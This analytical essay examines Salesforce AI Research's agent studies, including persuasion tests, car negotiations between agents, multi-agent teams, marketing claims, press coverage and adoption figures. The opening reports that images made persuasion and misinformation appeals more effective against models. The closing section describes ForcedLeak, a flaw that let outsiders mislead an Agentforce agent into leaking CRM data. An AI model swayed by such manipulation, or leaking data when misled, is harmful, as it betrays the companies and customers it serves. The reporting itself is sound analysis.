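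In the misinformation scenarios, pictures made appeals to credibility more effective, raising the average probability of the false answer from 0.078 to 0.125. Descriptions made no difference to those appeals, and pictures made emotional appeals only slightly more effective. Qiu and colleagues also reworded the text to fit the pictures, so the new wording may account for part of the effect.

Instructions can change the result. When Qiu and colleagues told GPT-4o to act as an assistant and hold strictly to its user's stated preference, pictures worked slightly less well than text. The shopper's assistant in Venkit and colleagues' example has the same role, so a firm instruction might protect it somewhat.

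Venkit and colleagues report that images increased commercial persuasion by about 17%, but do not state whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. They also write that "Stronger models are actually more vulnerable to visual manipulation." In a revised version of the study, *Seeing is Believing?*, however, more capable models were better at resisting ordinary persuasion and became more susceptible only when images carried misinformation.

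### Bargaining over a car

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had pairs of agents negotiate the sale of a car. Savarese is the last of the four authors. The agents had to settle ten terms, including price, warranty, delivery date and interior, and each had its own private priorities. The researchers told neither side, one side or both sides what the other cared about most, and ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement. They used the Chinese model Qwen3-235B and then repeated the experiment with another, DeepSeek-R1. These are the percentages of negotiations that ended without a deal:

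| Who knew the other side's priorities | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 13 | 11 |
| Buyer only | 12 | 5 |
| Seller only | 22 | 10 |
| Both sides | 14 | 8 |

Venkit and colleagues highlight the rise in failed deals from 13% to 22% when only the seller had the information. With 100 negotiations in each group, a difference of nine failures could easily be chance, and DeepSeek-R1 showed no rise. In a second experiment, the team ran Qwen3-235B again with neither side informed, and only 5% of deals failed. The failure rate is evidently too unstable to support a strong claim.

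There is better evidence that telling the seller about the buyer's priorities helped the buyer. Results were scored from 0 (the agent would walk away) to 1 (its ideal deal). The buyer's score rose by 0.07 with both models, while the seller's fell by 0.04 with Qwen3-235B and 0.02 with DeepSeek-R1.

Cosentino and colleagues used an LLM to extract each agent's beliefs about the other side from its written reasoning, and found that informed agents, including the sellers, generally identified the other side's priorities well. They then measured how far each offer moved towards what the other side wanted and how far it moved towards the agent's own top priorities. A good negotiator links the two, for example by offering a longer warranty in return for a higher price. The sellers made concessions but typically gained nothing on their own priorities. When they gave up their preferred model or interior,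 the final price differed by less than $1,000 on average. In the sedan negotiations with Qwen3-235B, the final price depended much more on the first price anyone proposed than on how much either side cared about price.

The instructions may have encouraged this. Both agents' prompts included the line "Making a deal is important!" and a statement that any deal above their walk-away point was better than none. But the informed agents were also explicitly advised never to give away for free something the other side valued, and they often did it anyway. Requiring both agents to write out a trade before every offer did not make the deals more efficient.

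Newer models can still make basic mistakes. In a negotiation from *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a GPT-5.1 buyer accepted a price of 55 for something worth only 41.4 to it, but a safeguard outside the model blocked the trade. One negotiation doesn't show how common such mistakes are, but a fixed price limit is an easy way to guard against them.

### Automatically designed teams

Agents can also work together on one task for the same company. Developers can divide the work by hand or use software that designs the team automatically. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, the paper the lab is taking to NeurIPS, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six automatic systems on science questions, advanced mathematics, software repairs and web research. Two of the six, MAS-Zero and MAS-Orchestra, are the lab's own.

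The "single agent" in the comparison answers each question five times, and its most common answer is used. This makes the comparison fair, because a team also calls a model several times and might do better simply by having more attempts. The automatic teams generally did poorly, at up to ten times the cost. The main exception was advanced mathematics, where they helped GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not the weaker models.

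Jwalapuram and colleagues suspected that these tests might not suit teams of agents, so they wrote 588 questions that should suit them better. Each question gives share prices and several investors' trades, and asks which investor could have reached a profit or loss target first or last. Agents can work on each investor separately before comparing them. With GPT-5, the single agent answered 57.0% correctly. MAS-Orchestra scored six percentage points higher at nearly twice the cost, while a team the researchers designed by hand scored 96.5% at about the same cost as the single agent.

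The hand-designed team did not help GPT-4o, which made too many mistakes in the individual steps. The team also used ordinary Python code to assign the work and pick the winner, so some of its advantage came from deterministic control, the same principle as in Agent Graph, rather than from having more agents.

The researchers found that much of the apparent teamwork in the automatic teams added nothing. In a system called DyLAN, agents running on GPT-5 agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases. Agents that all had the same general role did slightly better than agents assigned specialities, getting 54.4% correct against 53.4%. Half of the 14 workflows designed by another system, AFlow, asked the same question three times and combined the answers, which is almost what the single agent does.

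The findings also contradict the lab's earlier paper *MAS-Orchestra* (2026), which describes its system as adapting the team to the structure of each task. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that the system mostly used one of two expensive methods, debate or self-criticism, and used debate more often on the science questions than on the harder mathematics. Four people co-wrote both papers, which makes the criticism more credible because they had little to gain from it.

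*PACE* (2026), an audit of nine multi-agent studies, found a similar pattern against a baseline that is easier to beat, a model that answers only once. Five automatic systems, including both of the lab's, beat this baseline in between 28% and 50% of their comparisons. The hand-designed team beat it in all three of its comparisons, but those used the share-price questions from Jwalapuram and colleagues, so they are not independent confirmation.

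The lab is still trying to make automatic design work. Another paper on Salesforce's NeurIPS list presents a way to score a proposed team without running its agents. It reports accuracy gains of up to 8%, with as little as a tenth of the token use.

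## How agents are promoted, and what observers object to

Savarese's public message has changed little since 2025. He tells audiences that agents will take on a growing share of office work, but that LLMs are too erratic to do it alone, so companies need a system around the model. Salesforce sells such a system. The lab's experiments support the warning about LLMs well, but offer much less support for the claim that Agentforce solves the problem.

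### Promises and caveats

At a media roundtable in 2025, Savarese promoted new xLAM models, which Salesforce presented as cheaper and faster than ordinary LLMs. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he called the performance of LLMs "extremely unstable in terms of consistency" and "something that we don't really want deployed in the enterprise". His colleague Shelby Heinecke told the same reporters, "We have our work cut out for us". Savarese's criticism was awkward because Salesforce was selling Agentforce, which ran on an LLM.

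That year he also told Computer Weekly that a small model can match a large one at a narrow job, such as processing a product return, "as long as the use case is well specified". That condition is hard to meet for some jobs. A shoe shop can write down everything an agent needs to know about exchanging boots, but would struggle to do the same for calming an angry customer. Savarese still saw a role for large models in coordinating several agents.

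In his keynote at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, in October 2025, Benioff said that "AI alone is not enough" and that it needs other software to give it context. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that PepsiCo had rolled out Agentforce to 1.5 million stores, but that some Salesforce customers were surprised by how slowly companies were deploying agents.

Savarese gave at least two interviews at the conference. He told Forward Future, a company that covers AI, that "the human becomes an orchestrator" of agents. He said a product manager could build a prototype for a customer meeting without waiting for developers, and that personal agents might eventually make websites unnecessary. He cautioned that agents deal badly with uncertainty and conflict, so people have to stay involved throughout the work. He also said people are "still learning how to use the tools".

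The other interview was with the media company Every, which disclosed that the episode contained sponsored content in partnership with Salesforce. According to the episode notes, AI from Savarese's team powers more than 13,000 businesses, and Salesforce built an LLM for its developers "years before ChatGPT's release". If that LLM was CodeGen, which the lab released in 2022, the lead was only months, since ChatGPT came out that November. The caveat was again consistency, and the proposed remedy was simulation.

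In March 2026, Savarese told reporters at the AI Foundry briefing that personal agents would soon deal with companies' agents. According to CIO.com's report, *Salesforce AI Research identifies trends shaping agentic AI* (2026), he also argued that although models keep growing, "their performance is fundamentally saturating". The lab calls this "the saturation law, or the scaling law", which is confusing because scaling laws usually describe how models keep improving as they grow, though with diminishing returns.

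The claim looks too strong. On the simulated tasks in the Koa paper, the newer GPT-5.5 failed half as often as GPT-4.1. A few months earlier, Savarese had made a more defensible version of the argument, writing that training on text alone had reached saturation and that agents needed to learn from experience. Some of GPT-5.5's advantage may come from learning from such experience.

### The 12-to-18-month forecast

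The earlier argument comes from Salesforce's *Beyond the AI Hype* (2025), in which Savarese set out five trends for 2026. "Most will become enterprise reality within 12-18 months," he wrote at the end of 2025, which puts the deadline for his forecast between about the end of 2026 and the middle of 2027.

Simulation is furthest along, at least inside Salesforce, which used eVerse to test Agentforce Voice. But Savarese also predicted that buyers would ask "How many simulated hours has this agent completed?" and that regulators would demand proof. Salesforce's own testing doesn't show that either has happened.

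Another trend was ambient intelligence, in which an agent follows a sales call and offers help without being prompted. In March 2026, Itai Asseo cited Salesforce's redesigned Slackbot as an existing example. The lab was still developing a more ambitious one, the Proactive in-Meeting Support Agent (PISA), which can sit in on sales meetings and bring up information from the CRM. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Salesforce Brings Ambient Intelligence to Sales Calls* that Salesforce presented the idea as moving from research into everyday sales and service work.

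Agents that negotiate across companies are less developed. Savarese expected a "semantic layer", a shared vocabulary that would let agents from different companies understand each other's intentions, check whom they were dealing with and agree on terms. Google has adopted one piece of it, the lab's agent cards, in its own specification for communication between agents. But in the AI Foundry announcement, Salesforce said the lab was still investing in the layer and still defining the legal frameworks for negotiation.

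The fourth trend was EGI itself, for which Savarese gave a number: "90% accuracy won't cut it. Business requires 99%." He did not specify whether he meant 99% of answers, steps or whole tasks. If he meant whole tasks, each step of the six-step boot exchange would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time, assuming independent errors. The best model in the Koa paper completed 91% of its simulated tasks. Savarese also predicted new tests of business agents that measure consistency as well as capability. Salesforce has built some of its own, but he expected customers to write such measures into their purchasing requirements.

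The last trend was spatial intelligence, AI that can understand and act in three-dimensional space. It was not among the three trends Savarese presented in March 2026. To show its promise, he had pointed out that two pioneers, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, had independently bet on the technology. His article did not mention that Li is his wife, though this is public knowledge and Forward Future mentioned it.

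The forecast has partly come true for simulation and ambient intelligence, but there is less evidence of progress on the other three. The forecast period ends in about six months. The article also simplifies some of the evidence for the forecast. It describes preliminary evaluations at UCSF Health, which showed coverage of "up to 88%", as a pilot that "achieved 88% task coverage", and it presents an industry figure of 60–70% as what "traditional approaches deliver".

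### What Savarese means by safety

Savarese mostly treats safety as dependable behaviour in ordinary business use. He wants companies to test agents before deployment, as pilots log flight hours before they carry passengers. The comparison is imperfect because simulator hours measure how much an agent has practised, while a buyer needs to know how often it succeeded, preferably in situations it had not practised. Unlike a pilot, an agent can also change overnight if its supplier replaces the underlying model, making earlier test results unreliable.

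He also insists on human oversight, but people can't check everything. Salesforce counted 7.2 billion tasks by its AI agents and features in the three months to October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). Checking even 1% of them would mean almost 800,000 checks a day. Many of the tasks are probably trivial, so people would have to choose which ones to check.

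In the Computer Weekly interview, Savarese said an agent should therefore assess its own confidence and pass doubtful decisions to a human. He called for "some way" of doing this but did not propose one. If the shoe shop's agent is 60% sure which boots the customer means, it should ask for help. This works only if the agent's confidence matches its accuracy. An agent that is wrong but reports 95% confidence won't ask for help, and Savarese was worried about these confident errors.

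Savarese wants rules of conduct and legal limits for agents that bargain across companies. The lab plans to log agents' decisions and coordinate when they hand a case to a person, and it is working with Salesforce's lawyers and its Office of Ethical Use of Technology. These measures would help a company find out afterwards what its agent had agreed to and why, but they would not by themselves prevent a bad deal. In the lab's car negotiations, the sellers' agents made concessions that were legal but got little in return.

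Savarese does not discuss catastrophic risk in his article on the trends, and neither Computer Weekly nor Forward Future reports a comment from him on it. All three pieces are about business software, so he may well have discussed the risk elsewhere. In his Salesforce biography he describes himself as "committed to responsible AI governance globally", and the UN panel he sits on has collectively warned about loss of control.

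### Turning weak scores into a sales argument

Most of the lab's findings on reliability are bad news for anyone selling agents, but Salesforce's *Why Generic LLM Agents Fall Short in Enterprise Environments* uses one of them, the CRMArena-Pro results, to argue for Agentforce. "Generic LLM agents", meaning an LLM in a standard loop, succeeded about 58% of the time on single-turn tasks and 35% on multi-turn ones. The article argues that they failed because they lacked a company's data, workflows and safeguards. It says that Agentforce supplies all three and that Agentforce customers are getting good results, and concludes that businesses should use a platform like Agentforce instead of building their own agents.

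The main gap is that Huang and colleagues did not test Agentforce. Their results show that certain models did poorly in a simple loop, but not how much better the same models would do on Salesforce's platform. Salesforce could find out fairly easily, because the benchmark already runs inside a working Salesforce system. The company could put the same LLM into Agentforce, give it the same queries and publish both scores. Adding a third agent, built by competent engineers without Agentforce, would test the claim about building one's own.

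Salesforce instead reports that Agentforce resolved 70% of administrative chats at 1-800Accountant, an accounting firm, during busy tax weeks in 2025, and increased subscriber retention by 22% at the Brazilian media group Grupo Globo. The 70% figure has little in common with the 35% benchmark score. An administrative chat may be much easier than the benchmark's tasks, such as calculating which employee closed cases fastest, and Salesforce doesn't explain who decided that a chat was resolved. Retention also depends on prices, programmes and competitors, so to judge the 22% increase we would need to know what happened to similar subscribers who did not deal with an agent.

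Salesforce also misstates one of the numbers in a way that helps the argument. It writes that agents failed to get all the information they needed "in nearly half of our test cases (9 out of 20)", but the 20 cases were a random sample of conversations in which one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had already failed. Missing information therefore played a part in nearly half of that model's sampled failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed about two-thirds of its multi-turn tasks, so missing information would have played a part in around 30% of those tasks. This estimate is rough because 20 conversations are a small sample.

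The paper's prompts contradict most of the claim that the agents worked "without context from the enterprise data and metadata". Every agent received metadata in the form of the database schema, which lists the kinds of record the company keeps and how they are connected. Agents also received examples of how to use their tools, and could search the company's records, including its emails, call transcripts and internal knowledge articles.

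In the single-turn tasks, the query included the rules the agent needed. An agent that had to find the employee with the shortest handling time, for example, got a definition of handling time and instructions for dealing with transferred cases, but still often got the answer wrong. Salesforce's argument is stronger for the multi-turn tasks, where the agents had to get such rules from the simulated user.

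A follow-up Salesforce article, *Better LLM Agents for CRM Tasks*, makes the company's argument much stronger. It attributes the difficulty to a lack of CRM examples in the models' training and their unfamiliarity with how businesses work. Extra knowledge of the field helps a great deal, and telling an agent how to do a task usually helps more than telling it only what to achieve. On this view, an agent with access to data still needs the procedures explained, as would a new employee with a login and a list of database tables.

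The success of the lab's hand-designed team, which used ordinary code for part of its work, supports the same conclusion. A platform with this kind of structure built in could save a company a lot of engineering work and prevent many mistakes.

I think that is a good argument for putting structure around an LLM, and a reasonable one for buying that structure. It is a weaker argument against building one's own agent, because a company can write better instructions without Agentforce. A platform also doesn't remove the need for good data. In a conversation with Savarese that Salesforce published, the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that even the best AI companies feel their data is a mess.

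### How the press read the scores

Salesforce took the results as evidence about other people's agents, while the press mostly took them as evidence about agents in general. Slashdot's *Salesforce Study Finds LLM Agents Flunk CRM and Confidentiality Tests* passed on a report from The Register, a technology news site, which advised organisations to be wary of counting on unproven benefits. That advice is sensible and applies to Agentforce too.

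Several outlets misdescribed the test. MarTech's *Study shows AI agents struggle with CRM and confidentiality* contrasted "single-step" with "multi-step" tasks, and Slashdot "simple" with "multi-step" ones. But a single-turn task can take many steps, such as a series of database searches. The Decoder, an AI news site, came closer by attributing the drop to longer dialogues, but it left out that the agent has to work out what to ask.

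The results suggest that a company deciding where to use an agent should consider whether the requests it will receive are complete. Because of the mistake in these reports, a company might instead keep agents away from long procedures and trust them with short requests. These agents handled short requests badly when they were incomplete, as in "I need help with a refund."

TechRadar's *Surprisingly enough, it seems some AI agents aren't quite up to scratch* made a different error. It gave 35.1% as the average of the nine models and 54.5% as Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, but both are Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores. The first covers all multi-turn work at the business company, and the second covers only the routing tasks within that work. The nine models averaged about 25%.

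### Did Salesforce lose trust in LLMs?

In December 2025, The Information reported that Salesforce executives had begun telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on LLMs. Benioff had spent the previous year promoting Agentforce as a way to save money by automating work with LLMs. Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing, said the company had trusted LLMs more a year earlier. According to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, she attributed the decline to the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions. A spokesperson denied that Salesforce was retreating from LLMs and said it was being more intentional about how it used them.

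Morgan reports a fuller reply from Madhav Thattai in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* Thattai called LLMs "a remarkable technology" but said "the LLM alone is not sufficient". He said an agent also needs a company's data, a dependable way to carry out processes, and tools for monitoring its work. His example was the recruitment company Adecco, whose agents assess job candidates. The LLM makes the conversation natural, while fixed rules ensure every candidate goes through the same procedure. Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up* (2025) makes the same case and describes the added rules as "a step forward".

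The reply disputes the report's tone more than its substance. Thattai himself said that LLMs reason less consistently as workflows become more complex, and that "90% consistency is not okay" in finance or healthcare. He and Parulekar seem to agree about which tasks LLMs do badly. Using rules for those tasks is good engineering, and a company can do so while using LLMs more than ever for the rest.

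Thattai also said that Salesforce had held this view "from the start". Savarese had said something similar at the 2025 roundtable, months before The Information's report. But Salesforce announced Agent Graph only in October 2025, about a year after Agentforce went on sale. The company may always have believed that LLMs needed support but underestimated how much.

Benioff said that Salesforce's agents were about 93% accurate, which Morgan and a colleague judged too low for important business processes. They compared it with Six Sigma, a manufacturing quality standard that allows only a few defects per million. The comparison is harsh, since human staff don't meet that standard in conversation either. Savarese's 99% standard is fairer, but an agent that is 93% accurate still makes seven times as many errors as it allows.

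### Adoption and security

Salesforce's customers are using more AI, but it is hard to tell from the published figures how much of the growth comes from agents. In December 2025, Salesforce said more than 18,500 organisations had "begun their transformations" with its agents. Morgan described them as "adopting or deploying" Agentforce, so the total may include companies whose agents were not yet dealing with customers.

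A year later, the company reported the 7.2 billion tasks, up from 4 billion in an earlier period on a restated measure. EconoTimes notes that the count covers AI features as well as agents. It measures activity, and a task that an agent gets wrong may generate several more. A better measure would be the share of cases that agents resolve correctly without a person stepping in.

Salesforce earlier reported nearly $3.9 billion in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of current subscriptions, for Agentforce and Data 360 together. Data 360 is Salesforce's product for combining customer data, and companies can use it without agents. Even the combined figure is only about 8% of the $46.25–46.4 billion in revenue that Salesforce expects this financial year, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026).

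When Salesforce announced its December 2026 results, Benioff said that adoption and use of the company's AI were accelerating. Quarterly revenue rose 13% to a record $11.6 billion, of which $470 million came from Informatica, a data company Salesforce had acquired. Investors were less impressed by the forecast of 8–10% growth for the next quarter, and Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, reported that the share price fell sharply.

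Agentforce has also had at least one serious security flaw. In September 2025, Noma Security disclosed a vulnerability it called ForcedLeak, which could have let an outsider extract customer data from a company's CRM. Salesforce fixed it by preventing agents from sending data to web addresses not on an approved list. This rule operates outside the LLM, so it holds even when someone misleads the model.
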